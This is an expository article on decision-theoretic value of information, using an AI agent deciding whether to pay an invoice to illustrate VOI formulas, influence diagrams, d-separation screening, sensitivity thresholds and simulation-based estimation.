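# Estimating whether information an AI system cannot see would change its decision

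## What it means for unseen information to matter to a decision

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it acts. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system, such as a language-model program that pays bills or plans deliveries for its user. All of them act without seeing some of the facts, and it is hard for an agent to judge how important a fact is when it hasn't seen it.

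An agent can judge whether an unseen fact matters to a decision without knowing the fact. It needs the values the fact could take, a rough probability for each, and an idea of what it would do on learning each one. If the same action is best for every value, the fact has no bearing on the choice. If some value would make a different action best, the fact has *decision relevance*, and the agent can work out in advance how much it would expect to gain by switching.

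### The basic quantities

A *state* is one way the world might be, in as much detail as the decision requires. An *action* is something the agent can do. The *utility* u(a, s) is a number for how good it is to have taken action a when the state is s. The agent's *belief* P(s) is the probability it gives to each state. The *expected utility* of an action is then the average of its utilities, with the beliefs as weights:

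$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Standard theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) explains how the same rule extends to evidence the agent has yet to gather. For each state, we work out what the agent would observe, how its beliefs would change, which action it would then choose, and what utility that action would have in that state. We then average these utilities, weighting each by the agent's current belief in that state. We can do this before the agent makes the observation.

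For an observation X with possible results x, the *value of information* is the expected utility of deciding after the observation minus the expected utility of deciding now:

$$VOI(X)=\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

P(x) is the chance of seeing result x, and P(s | x) is the probability the agent assigns to state s after seeing x. The formula leaves out the utility lost by observing, which the agent subtracts afterwards.

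The *value of perfect information* is the special case in which the observation reveals the true state with certainty:

$$VPI=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a u(a,s)\;-\;\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The two terms differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. A fully informed agent picks the best action for each state, while an uninformed one has to pick a single action for all of them. No observation can do more than reveal the state, so the difference between the two terms is an upper bound on the expected gain from any new data, as *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on the design of research, states.

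### An invoice to pay or hold

Suppose an AI agent that handles a firm's bills receives an invoice, which it can pay or hold. Based on past invoices of the same kind, it estimates a 5% chance that this one is invalid.

| | Invoice valid (95%) | Invoice invalid (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +10 | −100 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Paying has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Holding has 0, so the agent should pay.

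Let p be the chance of invalidity, which the agent currently puts at 5%. Paying is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which falls to zero at p = 1/11, about 9.1%. This is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best action changes. A new fact can change the choice only if some possible value of it would move the agent's belief across that threshold.

Now suppose the agent could learn for certain whether the invoice is valid. In 95% of cases it would pay and gain 10, and in the other 5% it would hold and lose nothing, for an expected utility of 9.5. Without that information it can expect 4.5, so perfect information is worth 5. The whole gain comes from avoiding a loss of 100 on the 5% of invoices that the agent would otherwise have paid by mistake. A check that costs 6 is therefore not worthwhile, however thorough it is. Whether a check that costs 3 is worthwhile depends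 on how often it gives the wrong answer.

All of this depends on the 5% rate. If the true rate for such invoices were 10%, paying would be worth −1 on average, and the agent's arithmetic would not reveal the loss. An agent therefore needs a base rate from similar cases, or at least a range it can defend, to put a value on a fact it has not seen.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem began in the philosophy of probability. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes asked whether a person should prefer to act on the one of two equal probabilities that rests on more knowledge, and found the question highly perplexing. His Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, wrote an answer in a short note that was first published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

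Ramsey treated the best expected result an agent can obtain as a function of its belief p, and proved that the graph of this function curves upwards. In the invoice example, the best attainable expected utility falls in a straight line from 10 when p is zero to 0 at 1/11, then stays at 0 because the agent can always hold. New information would move the agent's belief above or below 5%, but the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 5%. Because the graph curves upwards, the average height at the two new beliefs, weighted the same way, is at least the height at 5%. The difference in height is the value of the information. Ramsey let the agent adjust its actions by small degrees, so in his proof all relevant knowledge brings some gain. With only two actions, the graph consists of two straight pieces, and information gains the agent nothing if both possible new beliefs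 lie on the same piece.

Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, was the first to publish the argument, in a 1931 paper. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs it. A bettor faces the same series of gambles in two situations, once with only a general description of each event and once with a more detailed one. The better-informed bettor can always choose the gamble that the general description favours, and departs from it only where a detail makes another gamble at least as good. More detail therefore never lowers the expected total, and raises it if any detail makes another gamble strictly better. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, now the standard reference, generalises the argument.

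Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer applied the idea to business. Their book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) used utility and subjective probability to analyze whether collecting more data would be worth the cost to a firm. Ronald Howard gave the theory its most familiar image in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and calculated the most that a firm should pay. The firm should spend no more than that amount on any real study of the quantity. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine in thermodynamics, an ideal machine that serves as a benchmark for real ones.

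### Uncertainty, surprise and correlation

How unsure an agent is about a fact can be a poor guide to how much learning it would improve a decision, as Howard's example shows. A firm is bidding for a contract and doesn't know its own cost, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to that, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, although the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. If the firm knows the rival's bid, it can bid just below it and win the contract whenever the price is high enough. If it knows only its own cost, it can adjust its bid but still can't tell which bids would win. Learning both facts would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so how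 much one fact matters depends on which others the agent already knows.

The invoice example shows the same thing with a single unknown. The agent is most uncertain when the chance of invalidity is 50%. It would then hold, and perfect information would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Perfect information is worth the same at a 5% chance, where the agent is nearly sure. Its value peaks at about 9.1, when the chance equals the threshold of 1/11 and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to the other.

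Surprise is also a poor guide to whether information matters to a decision, because it ignores consequences. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the information in an event depends only on its probability, and rarer events carry more. Howard objected that if a man is as likely to lose all his assets on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, the two events carry the same information. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) credits the statistician Morris DeGroot with a generalised form of Shannon's entropy (the average surprise) that includes the losses from a decision in the measure of uncertainty.

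Correlation is the subtlest misleading sign that information matters, because a correlated fact improves the agent's beliefs even when it doesn't change the decision. Suppose a fifth of invoices arrive on a Friday, and 8% of those are invalid, compared with 4.25% of the rest, for an overall rate of 5%. An agent that learned the day of arrival should revise its belief that an invoice is valid. But it would pay either way, because both rates are below the 9.1% threshold, so learning the day has zero value for this decision.

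A fact can even change how well the agent does without changing what it should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, and used optimisation software to compute whether each fact changes the best plan. In one task, the agent has to choose a blend of ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from 3,250 dollars to 2,800, but the same blend is still best. No plan could have avoided this loss, so asking about the price would have gained the agent nothing. The true price of maltose, however, does change the best blend. If the agent does not know that price, even the safest blend it can choose could fall about 9% short of the best result.

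Tang and colleagues also paired many of the relevant facts with irrelevant ones worded the same way. For example, the best set of routes changes if vehicle 1 must return to the depot by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. Language models are bad at telling such facts apart. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of their irrelevant counterparts. An agent that worked out how a fact would affect its plan before asking should have shown a much wider gap, so the results suggest that the models were mostly responding to how important a fact sounds.

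### Four reasons why a fact is out of sight

Whether a fact matters is a separate question from why the agent cannot see it. Tang and colleagues sort their hidden facts by cause (unwritten rules, accidents that morning, news too recent for the records, pending system updates, and clerical errors) and treat the cause as independent of the fact's effect on the plan. But the cause does determine which method the agent should use.

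Often the information is available, but the agent has not looked it up. The purchase order is in the firm's database, and one query would show whether it matches the invoice. By the value-of-information formula, the query is worth running if its gain exceeds its cost. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a decision maker never observed from information that it observed and later lost. A software agent with a surviving log can look up the lost information too, so the same formula applies.

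Other facts cannot be obtained before the agent has to act. For example, only an audit next spring might settle whether the goods met the contract. Perfect information is still worth 5, but that figure now measures the expected loss from not knowing, since the agent cannot buy the answer. The agent can instead use sensitivity analysis, which varies an uncertain number to find where the best action changes. If the chance of invalidity plausibly lies between 3% and 7%, the analysis would show that the agent should pay, because the whole range is below the threshold of 1/11. A range of 3% to 20% includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the agent would need methods that bound the possible loss and help it choose cautiously.

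Some facts are missing because somebody who knows them withholds them. The standard example in economics is the used car, whose seller knows its quality while the buyer does not. Berker and colleagues calculate that a perfect inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff if no payoff is negative. Without an inspection, the buyer can still draw inferences from the seller's silence. Likewise, if suppliers with bad invoices ignore requests for a delivery note more often than honest ones do, an unanswered request should raise the agent's estimate that the invoice is invalid, possibly past 1/11. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and the agent needs a model of why the value is absent. The cause of a fact's absence can't be neatly separated from its relevance here, since a supplier may withhold the fact precisely because it would change the agent's choice.

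The last kind of unseen information is facts the agent never conceived of, a condition called unawareness. For example, an agent that has considered only forged and duplicate invoices may receive a genuine one on which an intruder has altered the bank details. The formulas above sum only over the states on the agent's list, so they give this possibility no weight. The figure of 5 is then no longer a ceiling, since learning about the altered details could be worth far more. The agent therefore needs to make some allowance for possibilities outside its list, then test whether paying is still the best action.

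## Finding which unseen facts could change the choice

An agent that pays bills could look up many facts about an invoice, such as the purchase order, the delivery note or the supplier's history. Estimating how useful each one would be takes a lot of work, so it is quicker to first discard the facts that cannot change the choice. The agent can rule out some from the structure of the decision, before estimating any numbers. Once it has rough numbers, it can also rule out facts for which no plausible answer would move its belief across a decision threshold.

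Discarding useless facts also makes it easier to find the best action. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, note that an agent with two actions has four possible decision rules once it can see a yes-or-no fact. With five such facts, it has 2³² possible rules, over four billion, and dropping one useless fact cuts that to 65,536.

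### Drawing the decision

The usual way to lay out the structure of a decision is an *influence diagram*, which Ronald Howard and colleagues devised in the 1970s. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013) describes a notation in which ovals stand for uncertain facts, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utility. An arrow into an oval or a diamond means that its value depends on the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a rectangle means that the agent will know the value of that node when it decides.

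The diagram for the invoice problem has one of each shape. Utility depends on whether the invoice is valid and whether the agent pays, so the oval and the rectangle each have an arrow into the diamond. No arrow runs from the oval to the rectangle, because the agent doesn't know whether the invoice is valid. The agent can add other facts, such as the supplier's history, which affects validity, or a matching purchase order, which is more common when the invoice is valid.

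To find out whether an unseen fact matters, the agent adds an arrow from that fact to the decision and checks whether its best attainable expected utility goes up. If it does, the fact would be a *material observation*, meaning one whose removal lowers that utility. This test works only for facts that the decision doesn't affect. For example, the agent can't learn whether a supplier will complain about a late payment before deciding to hold the payment.

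### Which paths carry information

A full calculation would need all the probabilities, but the arrows alone often show that knowing a fact would not improve the choice. The rule for reading them is *d-separation*, which Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl described in 1988. It applies to every path between two items on the diagram, whichever way the arrows point. Each path is either open, and can carry information, or closed.

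A path along a chain, such as the one from the supplier's history through validity to utility, is open until the agent sees the middle fact. Once the agent knows that the invoice is valid, learning the supplier's history would not change its estimate of utility. A path through a common cause is also open until the agent sees the cause. Validity affects both the purchase order and the delivery note, so each is evidence about the other only while validity is unknown. A path through a common effect is closed until the agent sees the effect or one of its consequences. If the facts the agent has seen close every path between two items, those facts d-separate the items, and learning about one would give the agent no further information about the other.

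A fact that couldn't change the agent's decision may become able to once the agent learns something else. This is common, so the agent has to screen the remaining facts again whenever it learns something. Suppose 5% of invoices are invalid, and the accounting software flags every invalid invoice and every invoice from a new supplier. A fifth of invoices come from new suppliers, who are no more likely than others to send invalid ones. If the agent hasn't seen whether an invoice is flagged, learning that the supplier is new leaves the chance of invalidity at 5%, and the agent should still pay. If it sees a flag, the chance rises to 0.05/0.24, about 21%, and it should hold the payment. If it then learns that the supplier is new, which accounts for the flag, the chance drops back to 5% and it should pay.

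The screening test follows from this. Let D be the decision, O the facts the agent will already have seen when it decides, and U the utility that the decision can affect. An unseen fact X is worthless if O and D together d-separate it from U:

$$X \perp U \mid O\cup\{D\}$$

If this holds, each action has the same expected utility whatever X turns out to be, so learning X can't change the choice.

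### Gender and high school

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these.

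The only path from gender to accuracy runs through the prediction, since gender is one of its inputs. The prediction is the decision D, which the test treats as known, so the path is closed and gender cannot improve the prediction. High school has another path to accuracy, through education and the student's actual grade. Neither is an input to the prediction, so this path is open and high school passes the test.

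Whether an applicant's race is useful to the model depends on the model's other inputs. Race is connected to grades only through high school, so it adds nothing useful if the model already has the high school. If the university hides the high school, a model that obtained an applicant's race would benefit from using it.

The graph can also rank some facts by value without any numbers. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) proves that if one fact d-separates a second from utility, perfect information about the first is worth at least as much as perfect information about the second, provided that the decision affects neither. For a model that has seen nothing yet, knowing the quality of an applicant's education is worth at least as much as knowing their high school, which is worth at least as much as knowing their race. If all three cost the same to look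 up, the model should start with education. Such rankings tend to have gaps. In one of the paper's examples, with seven uncertain facts, the graph determines only six of the 21 possible comparisons.

### What a complete test can do

Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proved in 1998 that this screening test never discards a fact that matters. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for problems with a single decision, the test is also *complete*, meaning that it discards every fact that the graph alone can show to be worthless. For any fact the test keeps, they showed how to choose probabilities and utilities that fit the graph and make the fact material, so no other test that uses only the graph could safely discard more.

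The simplest such choice is a coin toss. Carey and colleagues describe an agent that earns 1 if it calls a coin correctly and 0 otherwise. It always earns 1 if it sees the coin and averages 0.5 if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5. When the path runs through a common effect, the proof uses a kind of code. Suppose the agent has to name a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1. It sees a message that is 0 if the bit equals a random key and 1 if it doesn't, so the message is a common effect of the bit and the key. The agent can work out the bit every time if it has both the message and the key, but can only guess if it has just one of them.

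Many agents make several decisions in a row, and what they see at one may depend on what they did at an earlier one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves that the result extends to these problems if they are *soluble*. Roughly, a problem is soluble if the agent still remembers whatever was important in its past observations. More exactly, the agent must be able to work out its best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything always meets this condition, and so do some agents that forget.

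With several decisions, the agent has to apply the test repeatedly. It deletes an arrow that provides no useful information for a decision, then checks the others again, because the deletion can close a path that made another arrow look useful. The order of deletion doesn't affect which arrows remain at the end. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that an arrow from an uncertain fact survives this process if and only if some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the fact material. The process can remove many arrows. In one of Shachter's examples, the agent knows five things by its third decision, including its own two earlier choices, and only one of them is useful.

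The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. When an agent makes two choices and its utility depends on both, the graph test keeps the earlier choice as an input to the later one. But the agent could have chosen the best pair in advance, so remembering the earlier choice doesn't increase its utility.

An agent that forgets can benefit from seeing its own past choices. In an example from Carey and colleagues, an agent sees a coin, makes a choice, and then makes a second choice without remembering the coin. It gets a reward of 1 if its second choice matches the coin. If it can see its first choice, it can use that choice to record the coin and get 1 every time. Otherwise it gets 0.5 on average. A software agent that restarts between steps, with only a log of its own actions, is in much the same position.

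This problem is not soluble, and nobody has proved a test complete for insoluble problems. The strongest existing test, which Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020, discards a fact if several conditions hold. One is that the rule behind the relevant actions carries no further information about the outcome, given those actions and the relevant observations. Carey and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary in the following sense. If it fails for every observation in a diagram, and every observation passes the simple test for a single decision, then each observation is material for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

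They left open whether the other conditions are also necessary. This is hard to prove because agents can pass information along by unexpected routes. In one diagram, the agent can encode a fact in two intermediate decisions and recover it later by comparing them, so it does equally well without observing the fact directly. The usual proof method then fails to show that the fact could be material. An agent that forgets can still safely discard whatever Lee and Bareinboim's test rules out, but it may keep some facts that a better test would discard.

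### When a fact passes the test

A fact that passes the test could change the choice for some set of numbers, but may not for the agent's own. For example, the day an invoice arrives passes because it is correlated with the invoice's validity, but the agent should pay regardless of the day.

The diagram also doesn't show how much a fact matters. Berker and colleagues define the most an agent could gain from information as the largest factor by which it could multiply the expected payoff, whatever the payoffs are, as long as none is negative. They prove that this maximum is always a whole number when the information is perfect and the agent remembers everything. They also prove that deciding whether it reaches a given level is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. The calculation is manageable if the agent can confuse only a few situations with one another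 at each decision.

A wrong diagram does more harm, because it leads the agent to discard facts that matter. Gender fails the test in the grade example only because Everitt and colleagues assume it has no effect on grades. If boys and girls from the same school tended to get different grades, the diagram would need another arrow, and gender would pass the test. Likewise, an agent that draws no connection between who approved an order and whether the invoice is valid will never check who approved it, even if one employee is approving false invoices.

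For this test, the arrows must not rule out a dependence that exists, but they don't have to show what causes what, as Everitt and colleagues note. An agent in doubt should draw the arrow, because an unnecessary arrow adds some calculation, while a missing one could cost it 100 on an invalid invoice. It can't draw arrows for facts it hasn't thought of, so those need a separate allowance.

### Finding the thresholds

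Rough numbers can shorten the list further. The simplest method is one-way threshold analysis, a form of sensitivity analysis in which the agent varies one input and holds the rest fixed. For p, the chance that the invoice is invalid, the threshold is 9.1%, as before. If p stays at 5%, the choice changes when the loss from paying an invalid invoice reaches 190, since 0.05 × 190 equals 0.95 × 10. Suppose the agent can also give a plausible range for each input:

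| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Value of paying over that range | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the invoice is invalid | 5% | 3% to 7% | 6.7 to 2.3 | 9.1% |
| Loss from paying an invalid invoice | 100 | 60 to 150 | 6.5 to 2.0 | 190 |
| Gain from paying a valid invoice | 10 | 8 to 12 | 2.6 to 6.4 | 5.3 |

None of the ranges reaches its threshold, so one-way analysis suggests that the agent should pay without looking further into any of the three inputs. Analysts often draw the ranges of value as horizontal bars in a tornado diagram, and here all three bars would stay above zero.

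Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that threshold-based measures reflect only how likely the choice is to change, not how much the change would gain. This is a good reason not to rank facts by their distance from a threshold, but it matters less for screening, because learning a fact that can't change the choice gains nothing.

The more serious problem for screening is that inputs can change together. Suppose the chance of invalidity, p, is 7% and the loss is 150, both within their plausible ranges. Paying is then worth 9.3 − 10.5 = −1.2, so the agent should hold. The threshold for one input depends on the values of the others. With a loss of 150, the threshold for p falls from 9.1% to 6.25%, which is within p's plausible range.

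According to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, varying one input at a time is the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis, but it misses many combinations of inputs. If all the combinations are points in a cube with the current estimates at the centre, changing one input at a time keeps the analyst inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With three inputs, the ball fills 52% of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25% (Saltelli, 2016). The ball never reaches the corners, where several estimates are badly wrong at once. Saltelli recommends spreading the test points as evenly as possible over the whole space.

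Researchers can also find joint thresholds in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities without decisions or utilities. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) computes how far one or more probabilities in a table can vary before the recommended decision changes, using an infectious disease network as an example. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) shows that finding the best way to change several probabilities in one table is about as complex as changing a single one, apart from an additional numerical step.

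### Two warning signs

Unseen facts can combine in the same way as uncertain inputs. Suppose the agent could check for two warning signs, a sender's address that the firm has not seen before and an amount above the supplier's usual range. Each appears on 20% of valid invoices and 30% of invalid ones, so each is 1.5 times as likely on an invalid invoice. Suppose also that the two signs are independent among valid invoices and among invalid ones.

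The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 5% chance of invalidity means odds of 1 to 19, or 1/19. The threshold of 1/11 means odds of 1/10. When the agent sees a sign, it multiplies the odds by 1.5:

- With one sign, the odds are 1.5/19, or about 0.079. This is below 1/10, so the agent should pay.
- With both signs, the odds are 2.25/19, or about 0.118. This is above 1/10, so the agent should hold.

An invoice is slightly safer when a sign is absent, so neither result of a single check would change the choice. An agent that screened the signs one at a time would therefore discard both and pay invoices that carry both signs, although 10.6% of those are invalid and paying them loses 1.65 on average.

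A reassuring fact can change the decision when combined with other facts. Suppose the firm has a signed delivery receipt for 30% of valid invoices and 20% of invalid ones. With no other information, the agent should pay whether or not there is a receipt. After both warning signs, however, a receipt lowers the odds to 1.5/19, so the agent should pay instead of holding.

*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) studies a measure that takes such combinations into account. The *same-decision probability* is the chance that an agent would still make the same choice after a further set of observations. In the invoice example, it is 100% for either sign alone and 95.75% for the pair, because the choice changes only on the 4.25% of invoices that have both signs.

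The same-decision probability can change sharply when the threshold moves. Renooij (2018) examines this dependence in *Same-Decision Probability*. If the loss from an invalid invoice is 150 instead of 100, the threshold falls to odds of 1/15. The agent should then hold if either sign is present, and the same-decision probability for the pair drops to about 63%. An agent that is unsure of the loss should therefore repeat the screening with the largest loss it finds plausible.

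Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten facts have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Chen and colleagues also prove that computing the value of several observations together is in the same complexity class as computing the same-decision probability. But if the facts are independent in the sense above, the agent can first screen them as a group. It multiplies the current odds by the most damaging ratio each fact could produce. If the result is still below the threshold, no combination can change the choice from paying to holding, and the agent can discard the whole group. In the invoice example, the product of the ratios would have to exceed 1.9 to change the choice. Two signs with ratios of 1.3 give 1.69, so the agent can discard both. Three such signs give 2.2, so it should keep all three and calculate what they are worth together.

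This shortcut can go wrong if the facts are not independent. If both signs tend to appear whenever a supplier changes its accounting system, a second sign adds little to the first, so multiplying the ratios overstates the danger and the agent keeps facts it could have discarded. The shortcut can also discard facts that matter, which is more dangerous. In the coded message example, the message and the key each have a ratio of 1, so the shortcut would discard both, although together they reveal the hidden bit. When facts may interact in this way, the agent has to estimate how likely each combination is on valid and invalid invoices.

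## Calculating what an unseen fact is worth

After discarding the facts that can't change its choice, the agent has to work out which of the others are worth looking up. Most sources are sometimes wrong, so the calculation has to allow for misleading answers.

### An imperfect check

Suppose the agent can compare an invoice with the firm's ledger. This check flags 80% of invalid invoices, but it also flags 5% of valid ones. The agent can work out the value of the check before running it:

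1. List the possible results. Here they are a flag and no flag.
2. Find the probability of each. Out of 100 invoices, 5 are invalid and the check flags 4 of them. The other 95 are valid and it flags 4.75 of them. The chance of a flag is therefore 8.75%.
3. Update the belief for each result. After a flag, the chance that the invoice is invalid is 4/8.75, or 45.7%. With no flag, it is 1/91.25, or 1.1%.
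4. Pick the best action after each result. A chance of 45.7% is above the decision threshold of 9.1%, so the agent should hold, which is worth 0. A chance of 1.1% is below it, so the agent should pay, which is worth about 8.79.
5. Average over the results. The agent gets 0 in 8.75% of cases and 8.79 in the other 91.25%, for an expected utility of 8.025.
6. Subtract the value of acting now, which is 4.5.

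The check is worth 3.525, or about 70% of the 5 that perfect information would be worth. If the check costs 3, the agent should run it, for a net gain of 0.525.

With only two actions and two results, there is a quicker way to do this. If the agent holds every flagged invoice and pays the rest, it saves 100 on each invalid invoice it holds and gives up 10 on each valid one. Let d be the share of invalid invoices that the check flags and f the share of valid ones, with d larger than f. Then:

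$$VOI=\max(0,\;0.05\times100\,d-0.95\times10\,f)=\max(0,\;5d-9.5f)$$

The value can't fall below zero because the agent can ignore the flags and pay everything. By the same formula, a check that catches 80% of invalid invoices is worth a cost of 3 only if it flags fewer than about 10.5% of valid ones.

A weaker check might flag 40% of invalid invoices and 25% of valid ones. Holding the flagged invoices would lose the agent 0.375 on average, because it would delay too many valid ones. A flag raises the chance that an invoice is invalid only from 5% to 7.8%, so the agent should pay whatever the result, and the check is worth nothing.

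### Information gain and value

The weak check does improve the agent's beliefs. The usual measure of that improvement is *information gain*, the expected fall in entropy (Shannon's measure of uncertainty). The weak check's information gain is about 0.0037 bits. A third check recognises only 1% of invalid invoices but never flags a valid one. Its information gain is lower, at about 0.0022 bits, but it saves the agent 100 on one invoice in every 2,000, so it is worth 0.05 per invoice. An agent that ranked these two checks by information gain would choose the weak check, which is worth nothing.

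Both measures have a long history. According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, David Blackwell compared experiments by how much they reduce expected loss, while Dennis Lindley used Shannon's theory to measure how informative they are. Some researchers now call Lindley's quantity the "value of information". For example, *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, defines the value of answering a subsidiary question as the expected fall in entropy about a main question.

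That definition is right for some tasks. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that information gain equals the value of an observation when the agent's job is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. This may describe a forecaster, but it doesn't describe an agent that has to pay or hold an invoice.

For other decisions, Tuisov shows that choosing by information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. In the proof, an agent must guess two hidden bits and can look at one of them. The first is a fair coin, and a wrong guess about it does little harm. The second is easier to guess, but a wrong guess does much more harm. Suppose the second bit is 1 only 10% of the time, and a wrong guess about the coin does 1% as much harm as a wrong guess about the second bit. The coin then carries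 1 bit of information and the second bit 0.47, but seeing the coin is worth only a twentieth as much as seeing the second bit.

Low information gain does put a limit on value. If I is the information gain in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.693) and L is the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong action, Tuisov proves that:

$$VOI\le L\sqrt{I/2}$$

For the weak check, L is 100 and the limit is about 3.6. The agent could therefore reject the check without further work if it cost more than 3.6. The limit is loose, though, because the check's true value is zero.

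### One input among several

A decision often depends on several unknowns, and the agent may be able to learn only one of them. Call that one X<sub>i</sub> and the rest X<sub>−i</sub>. The value of learning X<sub>i</sub> is:

$$V(X_i)=E_{X_i}\Big[\max_a E_{X_{-i}\mid X_i}\,u(a,X)\Big]-\max_a E_X\,u(a,X)$$

E stands for an average over the unknowns in its subscript. For each value X<sub>i</sub> could take, the agent finds the action with the best average result over everything it would still not know. It then averages those best results over the possible values of X<sub>i</sub> and subtracts the result it would expect from acting now. Health economists call the difference the expected value of partial perfect information, and use it to decide which medical research is most worth doing.

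Suppose the agent is unsure of both the rate of invalid invoices, which is 3% or 7%, and the loss from paying one, which is 50 or 150. All four combinations are equally likely, so paying is still worth 4.5 on average. If the agent learned only the rate, paying would be worth at least 2.3. If it learned only the loss, paying would be worth at least 2. Neither fact would change the choice, so each is worth nothing alone. If the agent learned both, it would hold the invoice in the one case in four where the rate is 7% and the loss is 150, avoiding an average loss of 1.2 in that case. The pair is worth a quarter of that, or 0.3. In other problems, two facts overlap, and the pair is worth less than their separate values added together.

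The value of a fact is the chance that it changes the choice multiplied by the average gain when it does. For the ledger check, that is 8.75% times 40.3, which again gives 3.525. Ranking facts only by how close they are to a threshold, or how likely they are to change the choice, is less reliable. Felli and Hazen re-analysed three medical decisions in their 1998 paper and concluded that such measures can "dramatically" overstate how sensitive a decision is.

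*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999), a follow-up, shows how much the two methods' results can differ. It revisits a published analysis of treatments for a type of throat cancer, in which the best option was surgery followed by radiation, worth 108 weeks of life adjusted for quality. The original analysts had used thresholds and judged the choice sensitive to five inputs, such as the risk of dying in surgery. Felli and Hazen found that perfect information about any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable input to learn, the chance of disease-free survival with radiation alone, was not among the five. Learning every input would have been worth about 6 weeks.

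Felli and Hazen had to choose the probability distributions themselves, based on the ranges in the original paper, so their exact figures are debatable. Other fields have similar examples, though. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, consider a choice between three protective systems of different strengths and costs. Learning more about the typical load has a 37% chance of changing the choice, and learning the true strength of the cheapest system has a 36% chance. But the first is worth €336,000 and the second €459,000, so ranking them by their chance of changing the choice would put the less valuable one first.

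### Estimating the value by simulation

With more than a few unknowns, the agent usually can't calculate the averages exactly and has to estimate them by simulation. The direct method is *nested simulation*. An outer loop draws possible values of the fact in question. For each one, an inner loop draws many sets of values for the remaining unknowns, averages the utility of each action over them, and records the highest average. The agent then averages these maximums and subtracts the value of acting now.

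This method makes facts look more valuable than they are. Suppose the agent tests a fact unrelated to validity, such as the invoice's font, and simulates 10 invoices for each font. There is a 60% chance that all 10 are valid, in which case paying appears to be worth 10. Otherwise, paying appears to lose money, so the agent records 0 for holding. These results average about 6, but the true value of paying is 4.5, so knowing the font appears to be worth 1.5. Simulating more fonts wouldn't help, because the same error affects every font. With 100 invoices per font, the apparent value falls to about 0.05.

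Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010), in *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations*, prove that this happens in general. An agent that takes the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high by luck, so the expected maximum is at least as large as the true one. The size of the error depends on the number of inner draws, not outer ones, so a large outer loop can make a badly wrong estimate look precise. Oakley and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 630 runs (21 outer draws with 30 inner draws each) to predict the error for any number of inner draws. When they tried this on a complex model of multiple sclerosis, they found that an accurate nested simulation would take too long to run.

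The most useful alternative came from Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, who replaced the inner loop with a regression. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw N complete sets of unknowns and calculate the utility of every action for each set.
2. For each action a, fit a smooth curve ĝ(a, x<sub>i</sub>) that predicts utility from the fact in question alone. The curve estimates the expected utility of the action for each value of the fact, and the scatter around it comes from the other unknowns.
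3. At each of the N values drawn, take the height of the highest curve. Average these heights, then subtract the average height of the curve that is best overall.

$$\hat V(X_i)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_a \hat g(a,x_i^{(n)})-\max_a\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat g(a,x_i^{(n)})$$

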